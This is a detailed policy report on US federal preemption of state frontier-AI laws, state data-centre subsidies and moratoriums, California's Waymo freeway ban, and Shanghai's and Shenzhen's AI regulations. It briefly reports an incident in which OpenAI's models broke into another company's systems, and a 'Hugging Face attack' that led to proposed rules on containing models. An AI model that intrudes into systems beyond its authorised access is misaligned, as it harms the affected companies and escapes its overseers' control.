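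The FRONTIER Act would therefore give the government more power to slow AI than any frontier law a state has passed. It is much weaker as a check on the president, who can dismiss the Commerce Secretary. Bullock noted in July that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If the president wanted a model released, California could not make Lutnick suspend it.

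The bill would leave states a smaller check. State attorneys general could choose to receive the developers' reports and could sue over breaches of the reporting and verification rules. They could seek daily fines and court orders. The current state frontier laws offer them neither for such breaches. But a state's case would have to stop whenever the US attorney general sued over the same violation, so a federal official who wanted to protect a developer could sue and then settle on lenient terms.

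The bill would also restrict the president. Suspension orders would become the only way for federal officials to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the Fable order might then be illegal, though the administration could argue that it had another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country. If courts rejected that argument, the bill might make it harder for the federal government to stop a model.

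### What states could no longer do

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits, and incident reporting. This is much narrower than the June draft's bar on all state rules about AI development, but it has no end date, while the June bar would have ended after three years.

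The word "new" makes it unclear what would happen to existing laws. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. It could also mean any obligation beyond those in federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, because it names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

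If that reading is right, there might be up to a year when no government could enforce a framework requirement against OpenAI or Google. The bill's limits on state law have no delayed start, so they would apply as soon as the president signed it, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks.

Smaller models raise a similar problem. The bill would limit state rules for all AI developers, but the duties it imposes would apply only above 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, neither the states nor the federal government could require safety disclosures from them until Congress changed the law.

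States would keep other powers. The bill does not mention whistleblowers, so the protections in California and Illinois should remain. It expressly preserves child safety laws, laws of general application and state rules on how governments use AI.

It also does not mention state bans or shutdown orders, perhaps because no state had any when Obernolte and Trahan wrote it. California would probably have to drop the independent testing that its agencies recommended in November, since outside evaluation is one of the three areas. But the wording does not clearly rule out the shutdown power they also recommended. Developers would surely argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal system of suspensions, and a court might agree. Still, it would be odd for Congress to stop California from asking for a report but let it shut down the model.

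### Ceiling, floor or neither

Supporters of a federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules, mostly argue that developers need one set of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state laws. The White House and the technology trade group CCIA also want a single standard. CCIA has been fighting state bills one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

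The federal government's greater capacity is a better argument for a ceiling than compliance costs, which seem to be low for the existing frontier laws. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more expertise and money than any state and is better placed to handle threats to national security. These advantages are a reason to have federal rules, but they don't explain why Illinois should be unable to add to them.

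A ceiling may exist mainly for political reasons. Obernolte backed the 2025 moratorium, and he accepted audits and penalties in a bill that also limited the states. Without those limits, few Republicans may vote for any federal duties. Someone who thinks the federal suspension power would prevent disasters could reasonably accept the trade, especially if state laws remained as mild as they are today.

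Opponents of any preemption doubt the trade would be fair. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up consumer and child safety laws for nothing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said states should keep leading. Haworth's criticism applies much less to the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the bar on state laws and added the suspension power.

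Bullock takes a position between these two. He would let Congress replace state rules one subject at a time, so a federal audit system would replace only state audit rules. The July bill comes close to this, but its permanent bar does not resolve his worry about the future, because states could not require better audits if the federal ones turned out to be weak.

A federal floor avoids that problem by letting states be stricter. But developers could then face up to 50 additions to the national rules, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would see this as any better than the current patchwork. It might be somewhat better, because a developer might be able to satisfy most current state duties by obeying federal law. The FRONTIER Act requires independent audits, so Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of its own law, and California and New York could accept federal incident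 reports.

The choice matters more for laws that states have not passed yet. If Congress sets only a floor, California could enact all of its November recommendations, including independent testing. Developers would then face a state restraint that the president could not lift, in addition to the federal one.

### Money in the campaign

The AI industry has spent heavily to elect politicians who favour a single national standard. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a serious federal replacement.

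In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The attack was also a warning to legislators elsewhere that sponsoring an AI safety law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

If Leading the Future hoped to deter state legislators, it had little success, since New York and Illinois both went on to enact frontier AI laws. Its money may have done more to keep legislators from introducing other bills, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

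### The midterms and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act made little progress after July. By early September it had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take it up that month and hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In mid-September Trahan and another Democrat, Don Beyer, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act on AI immediately. The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since.

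Democrats then won the November midterm elections and will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign. But the result changed who needs to compromise on preemption. Trahan had accepted limits on state laws when Republicans ran the House, but in the next Congress her own party will decide which bills reach a vote.

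On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal bill does. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, so it is unclear how a court would decide which law is more protective. California, for example, gives developers more time to report an incident than the bill does, but it also protects whistleblowers. Obernolte may not support the change, given how long he has campaigned for preemption.

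H.R. 9925 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it by then. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but a new version would need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of Trump, who wants a minimally burdensome standard. He could veto a bill that let California set stricter rules, and Democrats have little reason to pass a bill that prevents California from doing so. The state laws will therefore probably remain in force through most of 2027, while California decides whether to adopt its own shutdown power.

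## How else do US states speed up or hold back AI?

The frontier-model laws are a small part of what US states do about AI. Most states give tax breaks to companies that build data centres, the warehouses of computers where AI models are trained and run. A few also waive rules for AI companies or pay for public computing. In 2026, though, many states and towns turned against data centres. Denying a data centre permits or electricity can slow AI more directly than a disclosure law like California's SB 53, but developers can often build somewhere else.

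### Tax breaks for data centres

Forty states subsidise data centres, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by CBPP, a think tank that studies state budgets. The most common subsidy is an exemption from sales tax on equipment, which is valuable because AI chips are expensive. Texas has a state sales tax of 6.25%, so the exemption saves a company up to $62.5 million on $1 billion of equipment for a data centre there. The company can save again when it replaces the chips a few years later.

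The cost of these exemptions has grown much faster than states expected. The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) put the cost of the Texas exemption at $14.6 million for the 2014–15 two-year budget and a projected $3.3 billion for 2028–29. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that in 2023 Texas expected to forgo about $130 million in 2025, but its next estimate was over $1 billion. Virginia, which has the most data centres, gives up $1.9 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026).

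Estimates of what Georgia's data center tax breaks cost vary widely. Fortune cites an official estimate of $2.6 billion a year, while WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* describes a state analysis that found a loss of $474 million in one recent fiscal year. Fourteen other states do not disclose what their tax breaks cost, according to News From The States' *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

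Some groups dispute that this money is lost. MultiState, a government relations firm, argues that Virginia would probably not have attracted so many data centres without the exemption, so the state could never have taxed them all. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends the exemptions as good tax policy.

MultiState's argument may be right about Virginia, but if the exemptions mainly decide which state gets a data centre, they look less important to AI as a whole, because they affect where computing power is built more than how much is built. Repealing every exemption would make equipment perhaps 4 to 7% more expensive in most states, and companies that are desperate for computing power would probably pay the extra.

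Some states have started to cut back their subsidies for data centres. CBPP found bills to restrict them in at least 25 states in 2026, and eight of those states passed one. Only Maine repealed all its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' programmes. Arizona stopped offering new tax incentives for three years, and Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centres use, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods.

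### Sandboxes, computing rights and public computers

States can also promote AI by relaxing their own rules. Utah opened a "regulatory sandbox" for AI in 2024. A company can ask the state's AI office for an agreement that reduces its fines or gives it time to fix a breach before the state penalises it. An agreement lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it once. Under one agreement, announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

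Texas started its sandbox the same month. Companies can test an AI system there for up to 36 months without some of the licences that state law normally requires, and the state cannot punish them for breaking a rule it has waived. The state cannot waive its bans on the most harmful uses, such as AI designed to encourage suicide or crime.

These sandboxes speed up the use of AI in fields that states regulate heavily, such as medicine. They do little for a company training a frontier model, because few state rules restrict training.

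Montana took a broader approach in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act, which lets the government restrict people's lawful use of their own computing resources only if the restriction is necessary for a compelling public interest and goes no further than that interest requires. US courts apply a similar test to many limits on free speech, and most of those limits fail it. The act could therefore make it hard for a Montana agency or city to regulate AI, though a later legislature could amend or repeal it. The act also counts preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, so a town could still restrict one that was too noisy.

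Public computing projects are a more direct form of help. SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and others who cannot afford the computing power that big developers have. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but these provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

New York's Empire AI is further along. Universities in the state share its computers, which are at the University at Buffalo, and it has more than $500 million in public and private funding. That is a lot for academics, including those who study AI safety. But companies are spending nearly $700 billion on data centres this year, according to Fortune, and Empire AI's total funding is less than 0.1% of that.

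### Why a refused data centre matters

A data centre needs land, electricity and usually water. Local governments control land use through zoning. State regulators help decide how large customers connect to the grid, and a state environmental agency may have to approve backup generators or water use. If one of these bodies refuses, the data centre cannot operate at that site. SB 53 does not give any official similar power to block an AI model.

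Blocking one 50-megawatt data centre would remove enough computing power to train about eight models a year at the state frontier laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. This rough estimate assumes that each AI chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and does 10^15 useful operations a second. The data centre could then run 25,000 chips, which would take about 46 days to do 10^26 operations.

Refusing data centres is a blunt way to restrain AI, though. Zoning officials cannot tell whether the computers will train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Existing data centres keep running, so a developer short of computing power can prioritise training and serve fewer customers. The effect also comes late, because a data centre refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2028.

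### State moratoriums

McGuireWoods counted data centre moratorium bills in at least 15 states in 2026. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*, some would have stopped only large projects, but Virginia's proposed threshold was just 1 megawatt, and Wisconsin's bill would have stopped existing data centres from operating.

Only the Maine and New York legislatures appear to have passed one of these bills, and neither bill had become law by early December. Maine's would have paused new data centres above 20 megawatts for 18 months. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a $550 million project at a former paper mill in Jay. Her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* says that she supported a moratorium in general, but that Jay had lost hundreds of jobs when the mill closed and had worked on the project for two years.

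In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for data centres above 20 megawatts. The votes were 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill and issued a milder executive order in July. Supporters were still rallying for the bill on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

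Governors have therefore done more than legislatures to restrict data centres across a whole state:

| | New York | Texas | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 14 July 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Main effect | Pauses state environmental permits | Pauses new grid connections | Withholds state permits until local governments approve |
| Data centres covered | 50 megawatts or more | Those seeking a grid connection | Full requirements apply above 25 megawatts |
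| How long | Until a state review ends, in about a year | Until an audit ends | Not a temporary pause |

Hochul's order has large gaps. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete and those that need only local permits, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It also exempts data centres used mainly for education or certain kinds of research, which would probably cover Empire AI.

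The Texas order is more surprising, because Governor Greg Abbott is a Republican and the state had long courted the industry. Abbott told regulators and the main grid operator to stop approving connections until the audit was done (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). The audit covers up to 300 projects, mostly data centres, though the grid operator had already planned some of it (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). Policy watchers questioned whether it would do much to curb growth (Cobler 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). Industry leaders praised it, which suggests they didn't see it as a serious obstacle.

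Pennsylvania's order may be the toughest of the three, though it is not formally a moratorium. McGuireWoods thinks it effectively gives local communities a veto. Many communities would use that veto in a year like 2026.

### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

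Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned data centres outright. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote. One Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Other measures, including some in Illinois, were only advisory.

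Most of these places are small, and a ban in a town of a few thousand people removes only a few possible sites for data centres. The results matter more as a warning to state politicians. Ruddock notes that the next governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for pauses, and McGuireWoods mentions a possible statewide vote in Ohio in 2027 on banning data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

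*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The voters were not trying to slow AI for safety's sake, so companies might win some of these communities over by paying for their own power plants and grid upgrades. In March, large data-centre operators pledged to the White House that they would build, bring or buy all the energy they use. If they keep that promise and electricity bills stop rising, much of the opposition could fade, even if the models run in the data centres become more dangerous.

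### Building elsewhere

A data centre does not have to be near its users, because a request can cross the United States in less than a tenth of a second and no customers are waiting while a model trains. A developer that New York turns away can look for a state with spare electricity, a sales tax exemption and a town like Jay that wants the jobs, or it could go abroad. Megally, LeDoux and Ohlenforst (2026), in *Texas Takes Aim at Data Centers*, warn that cutting Texas's incentives could make the state less competitive with places that are "actively courting these projects".

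Moving to another state still takes time. A company that has waited two years for a grid connection may have to start again at the back of the new state's queue. Data centres had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of power in New York by May 2026, according to Foley & Lardner. Developers would never have built all of that, because they often apply in several places for the same data centre. But neighbouring states would find it hard to absorb even half of it quickly.

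One state's refusal therefore delays a developer and costs it some money, while refusals by many states at once could limit how much computing power the country has. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared in July that Hochul's pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere to do the same. Less than three weeks later, the Republican governor of Texas paused connections in that state, one of the main places developers might have gone instead.

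The federal government has also left states more freedom on data centres than on frontier models. The bill President Trump requested in his executive order would leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms. The FRONTIER Act's limits on states do not cover zoning or electricity either. The federal government could still avoid some state restrictions by putting data centres on federal land or by claiming more control over connections to interstate power lines.

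### How California took Waymo off its freeways

States can also stop companies from using an AI system. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction closure and that its cars had not hit anything.

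The DMV could act this quickly because driverless cars need its permission to be on the road. California requires a company to get one permit to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them to the public. A separate state commission licenses companies that charge for rides. The DMV can attach conditions to its permits and change them later, so it added a freeway ban to Waymo's without having to sue, prove that Waymo had broken a law or wait for an injury. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so the company has to show that its cars are safe.

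Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the DMV's order covered only California (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV had used the same power more severely in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

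California has been stricter with driverless cars than with frontier models. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. When Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone, the state took them off the freeway, although they had not hit anyone. The main difference is that driverless cars need a permit and frontier models do not.

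A licence for frontier models would be harder to design than one for self-driving cars. Officials can watch a car on the road and have decades of experience judging safe driving, but nobody has a comparable test for a model that might help build a weapon. California also controls its own roads, while a company can offer a model to Californians from a server in another state. Still, the Waymo case shows that a state can stop a leading technology company within the state's borders when the law allows it.

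### Do the states push or restrain?

So far the states have probably done more to speed up AI than to slow it, judged by how much computing power they have helped companies build and how much they have prevented. Most states still subsidise data centres. McGuireWoods cites an estimate that opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, a figure that seems to date from 2025. Even if the total is now several times higher, a delayed data centre may still open and a blocked one may be built in another state. Companies are spending nearly $700 billion in one year. They would have spent most of that without tax breaks, so the subsidies have sped up AI less than their size suggests.

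Most of the new data-centre measures that states adopted in 2026 cut subsidies or restricted construction, so counting only that year's changes would give the opposite answer. Such changes could start to affect the national supply of computing power in 2027 if Texas and Georgia adopt the pauses that their next governors have called for and Ohio votes for a statewide ban.

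## What do the Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations do?

Shenzhen and Shanghai each passed a regulation in 2022 to promote their AI industries. Both promise companies data, computing power, money and customers. They also ban some harmful uses of AI, but set no fines of their own. They call for closer scrutiny of high-risk products and leave the details to later rules. Neither requires developers to plan for a catastrophe or report dangerous incidents to the city. Since 2024 both cities have added subsidies worth hundreds of millions of yuan a year, mostly to make computing power and AI models cheaper.

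### Two regulations from 2022

Shenzhen passed its AI regulation on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. Shanghai passed its own later, on 22 September, but it took effect earlier, on 1 October. Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) has 73 articles, and Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) has 72.

Both regulations were in force before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and their contents reflect that. Shanghai's regulation has separate articles on chips, robots, driverless cars, drones and medical devices, but none on the general-purpose models that the US state laws cover. Its definition of AI is still broad enough to include them.

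Shenzhen used its special economic zone powers, so its regulation rests on the "basic principles" of national law. The standard English translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, omits those words. It also changes "may" to "shall" in Article 41, which makes the city's promise to help pay for companies to upgrade their equipment with AI sound firmer than it is.

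In each city, the department mainly responsible for overseeing the AI industry also has the job of promoting it. In Shanghai this is the Commission of Economy and Informatization, and in Shenzhen the Industry and Information Technology Bureau. Other departments handle their usual subjects, such as online content and product quality.

### What the cities promise AI companies

Shanghai must maintain and publish an up-to-date list of government data that companies can use. Article 18 emphasizes data on health and driverless cars, and small companies must get fair access. Shenzhen must build a platform for open public data. Companies there must normally remove identifying details from personal data before passing it to someone else.

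The provisions on computing power are more ambitious. Article 13 of Shanghai's regulation requires the city to plan how to supply public computing power and to make sure that small companies can get it. Article 32 lets officials relax limits on building height and density for important AI projects and give them priority for electricity connections. An American county, by contrast, can block a data centre by refusing to rezone the land. Shenzhen's government must resolve problems with electricity, land and permits for network infrastructure.

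Both cities also promise funding, though neither regulation gives an amount. Shanghai can offer grants, cheaper loans and investment from government funds, with a preference for young companies. Shenzhen can invest through a government fund and guarantee loans to start-ups.

Government purchasing gives AI companies customers as well as revenue. Public bodies in both cities must take the lead in using AI. In Shanghai, a government buyer can get approval to purchase an innovative product without a public tender, even if its price would normally require one. This would help a start-up with a good product but no record of large contracts, though it could also help one with good connections.

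Shanghai offers skilled workers help with housing, health care, schools and household registration. Registration largely determines which local public services a family can use, and it is hard for outsiders to get in Shanghai. Shenzhen's regulation offers similar benefits but does not mention registration.

Most of these articles direct officials to "support" or "encourage" something, and neither regulation gives a company a remedy if the city fails to do so. The cities could probably have done much of this without a regulation. For example, Shenzhen's guides to its computing vouchers list several policy documents as their basis, but not the 2022 regulation. Some later schemes do cite it, including the Qianhai Authority's *关于支持人工智能高质量发展高水平应用的若干措施*, measures for a business zone in Shenzhen that pay up to half of an AI company's office rent, to a maximum of 3 million yuan a year.

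### Trial use without a standard

Article 44 of Shenzhen's regulation allows companies to try out some AI products before China has a standard for them. The product must meet four conditions:

- no national or local standard exists for it
- it meets an advanced international standard or specification
- it is low-risk
- it does not involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety

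A qualifying product can go through "tests, experiments, pilot projects, and other methods", in CSET's translation. Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) describes this as permission for testing and trial use. Article 44 does not mention selling the product, and it does not exempt a company from a licence that another law requires.

Shanghai's regulation is looser than Shenzhen's. Article 65 encourages trials of both low-risk and medium-risk products, with disclosure beforehand and official control afterwards, and does not require an international standard. It also requires the city to explore regulatory sandboxes, which Utah and Texas already have. For driverless cars, the city's industry, transport and police departments write the rules for road tests.

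Suppose a Shenzhen company has made software that sharpens X-ray images for doctors. China has no standard for this software. The company considers it low-risk and wants to try it in three hospitals.

- **Permission for a trial.** The software meets an advanced international standard, so Article 44 looks promising. But if the software blurred a tumour, a patient could die. Officials could easily decide that it involves personal safety, in which case Article 44 would not apply.
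- **Ethics review.** Article 46, on medical devices, is more useful. It encourages hospitals to recognise each other's ethics reviews of clinical trials, so the second and third hospitals might accept the first one's review. They do not have to.
- **Checks by the company.** Under Article 72 the company must assess the harm its software might do. As a low-risk product, the software would also need some form of disclosure before use and tracking afterwards. If the company shares patients' data, it must normally remove identifying details.
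- **Registration.** National law requires most medical devices, generally including software that processes medical images, to be registered before anyone sells them. The provincial regulator registers medium-risk devices and the national one registers high-risk devices, so Shenzhen cannot approve the product itself. Article 46 does allow the use of test reports from officially recognised outside laboratories, which might save some time.
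- **Finding customers.** Once the software is registered, Article 46 encourages the city's hospitals to use products of this kind.

The company thus still has to go through the national system, but can do so somewhat faster. Article 44 would be a much better fit for software that schedules X-ray appointments. But a harmless product with no standard to meet and no licence to obtain may not have needed special permission anyway. It is unclear how many companies have used the article.

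### High-risk products and ethics committees

On paper, both regulations could slow AI more than California's SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to review a model before its release. Shanghai's Article 65 puts high-risk AI products and services on a list and subjects them to a compliance review. The review tests for "necessity, legitimacy and controllability", according to the city's English version, Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Shenzhen's Article 66 requires risk warnings and an advance assessment for high-risk applications. A demanding official could use either provision to delay a product for months.

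However, neither regulation defines "high-risk". Each leaves the procedures to separate rules from the city government, and it is unclear whether either city has issued them. Without those rules, a company cannot tell whether its product needs a review, who would carry it out or what would happen if it failed. The lawmakers may have wanted to see how the technology developed before listing high-risk products, but they have now had four years to watch it, including the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

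Both regulations also provide for an AI ethics committee. Shenzhen's has the wider role, since it must write guidelines and also assess and supervise how well companies follow ethical norms. But the Industry and Information Technology Bureau, which hands out AI subsidies, does the committee's daily work. Shanghai's committee consists of experts who write guidelines, advise officials and assess the risks of AI in fields such as health and public safety. Neither regulation lets its committee fine a company or stop a product, and neither committee has an obvious public record of decisions.

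Ethics review may develop faster under national rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments have issued trial measures on ethics reviews for AI research and development, according to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme to work out how to carry out these reviews (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). It will begin in provinces and province-level cities with national AI pilot zones, including Shanghai and Guangdong, Shenzhen's province. If local committees become more active, it may be because of the ministry's orders rather than the 2022 regulations.

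### Banned uses

Both regulations bar companies from offering AI products that endanger national security, violate privacy or discriminate against users by race, sex or religion. Companies also may not use algorithms to cheat consumers, for instance by charging loyal customers more, or make deepfakes that the state prohibits. Shenzhen also bans products that endanger physical or mental health. Shanghai also bans discrimination by age and occupation, and the use of algorithms to create a monopoly.

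Shanghai's regulation has a separate article on AI at work. Employers that use AI to hire, promote or discipline people may not set discriminatory conditions. Unlike Colorado's original AI Act, the article does not require companies to take care to prevent discrimination, and it sets no fine.

Much of what these lists ban was already illegal under national law, and the penalties also come from national law. Under Article 72 of its regulation, Shenzhen punishes banned uses according to the Civil Code and national laws such as those on personal information and consumer rights. Shanghai's regulation has no penalty clause, so officials there would also have to use other laws. This makes the bans' effect hard to trace, because a case against a company that overcharged its customers would probably be recorded as a consumer case.

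Article 72 also requires people who research or use AI to assess how their products might harm national interests, public security, business or individuals. This covers more kinds of harm than the US frontier laws do. But the article's penalty clause covers only the listed banned uses, not failure to do the assessment. Companies also do not have to publish their assessments or send them to anyone.

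If a company's AI makes public decisions or affects the public interest, Shenzhen requires the company to explain the algorithm in terms that ordinary people can understand. Shanghai only encourages companies to do this.

### Leniency for minor violations

Article 65 of Shanghai's regulation lets city departments draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish. Officials would deal with these through criticism, guidance or a meeting with the company. For example, a start-up that submitted a required document a week late might get a phone call instead of a fine.

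Such a list would add little leniency, because China's national law on administrative penalties already exempts minor violations that do no harm and that the offender corrects in time. The list would mainly tell companies in advance which violations officials consider minor. It would not protect them from criminal charges or from lawsuits by people they had harmed, and officials would struggle to classify a leak of thousands of medical records as minor.

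Shanghai's list could still make companies bolder, which seems to be its purpose. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), which reprints an article from the state magazine Outlook Weekly, praises the regulation for giving new kinds of business "a certain degree of room for trial and error". The list could cover every AI company in the city, whereas Utah's sandbox helps only companies that ask for an agreement. It is unclear whether any department has drawn up such a list.

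This is how the main provisions of both regulations compare:

| Provision | Who applies it | Penalty | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | City departments | None | Shenzhen has an open-data platform |
| Computing power and funding | Mainly industry and science departments | None in the regulations | Vouchers, grants and investment funds |
| Government purchasing | Public bodies and, in Shanghai, state-owned companies | None | Both cities have published lists of tasks for AI |
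| Trial use | City departments | None | Unclear |
| Review of high-risk products | City governments and their departments | None | Unclear |
| Ethics committees | The committees; Shenzhen's industry bureau runs its committee's daily work | None | No obvious record |
| Banned uses | Regulators acting under national law | Those in national law | Unclear |
| Leniency list (Shanghai only) | City departments | Not applicable | Unclear |

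Some of the gap between the promoting and restraining provisions may arise because cities have more reason to announce a subsidy than to announce that they delayed a local company's product. But companies need to know about a review before they can comply with it, so regular reviews should have left more evidence.

Under the purchasing provisions, both cities have published many tasks for AI companies. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, the city's fourth list of tasks that it wants AI companies to take on, includes 50 in government services alone. One is an assistant that helps residents deal with officials and must answer correctly more than 90% of the time. Outlook Weekly reports that Shanghai published 50 similar challenges from eight of its state-owned companies.

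### Vouchers and grants

The cities have helped companies financially mainly through vouchers, which pay part of their bills for computing power, AI models or training data. Shenzhen's current scheme dates from December 2024, when Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024) reported that the city would spend up to 500 million yuan a year on developing and training models. Shanghai followed in July 2025 with vouchers worth 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

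| | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Renting computing power | Up to 30% of the rent | Up to 50% of the contract, or 60% for companies less than a year old; at most 10 million yuan a year each |
| Total for computing power | 600 million yuan | 500 million yuan a year |
| Using AI models | Up to 50%; at most 5 million yuan each | Up to 30%; normally at most 1 million yuan a year each, and never over 2 million |
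| Total for using models | 300 million yuan | 100 million yuan a year |
| Buying training data | Up to 30%; at most 5 million yuan each | Up to 30%; at most 2 million yuan a year each |
| Total for training data | 100 million yuan | 50 million yuan a year |

Shenzhen has raised the limit on how much an applicant can claim in computing vouchers each year. The limit was 3 million yuan under an earlier version of the scheme, according to Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), and is 10 million yuan under the new scheme, according to the bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). The December 2024 measures were to last two years, so they expire in mid-December 2026 unless the city renews them.

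City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization promised AI companies another 1 billion yuan a year for five years. Two months later the city announced a package for AI in manufacturing. It offers a company up to 40 million yuan towards renting computing power for industrial models and AI agents, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026).

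These sums matter very little to a frontier developer, but they can help a small company a great deal. Training a model at the US state laws' threshold would take roughly 28 million chip-hours, at the chip speed assumed earlier for a 50-megawatt data centre. At 14 yuan (about $2) an hour, that would cost around 390 million yuan, and Shenzhen's largest computing voucher would cover less than 3% of it. But a start-up that spends 2 million yuan adapting an existing model could get half of that back, or 60% in its first year.

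The vouchers therefore probably speed up the use of AI more than frontier research. Public investment may do more for developers. Outlook Weekly reports that a Shanghai government fund set up in July 2024 had committed more than 7 billion yuan by April 2026, and that it had invested in one in four of the city's AI companies that raised money in 2025. A fund under a city-owned company also backed MiniMax, now one of China's leading developers, in 2023. Private investors might have provided some of this money anyway. In January 2026 StepFun, another Shanghai developer, raised over 5 billion yuan in one round, five times the value of all the vouchers the city announced in 2025.

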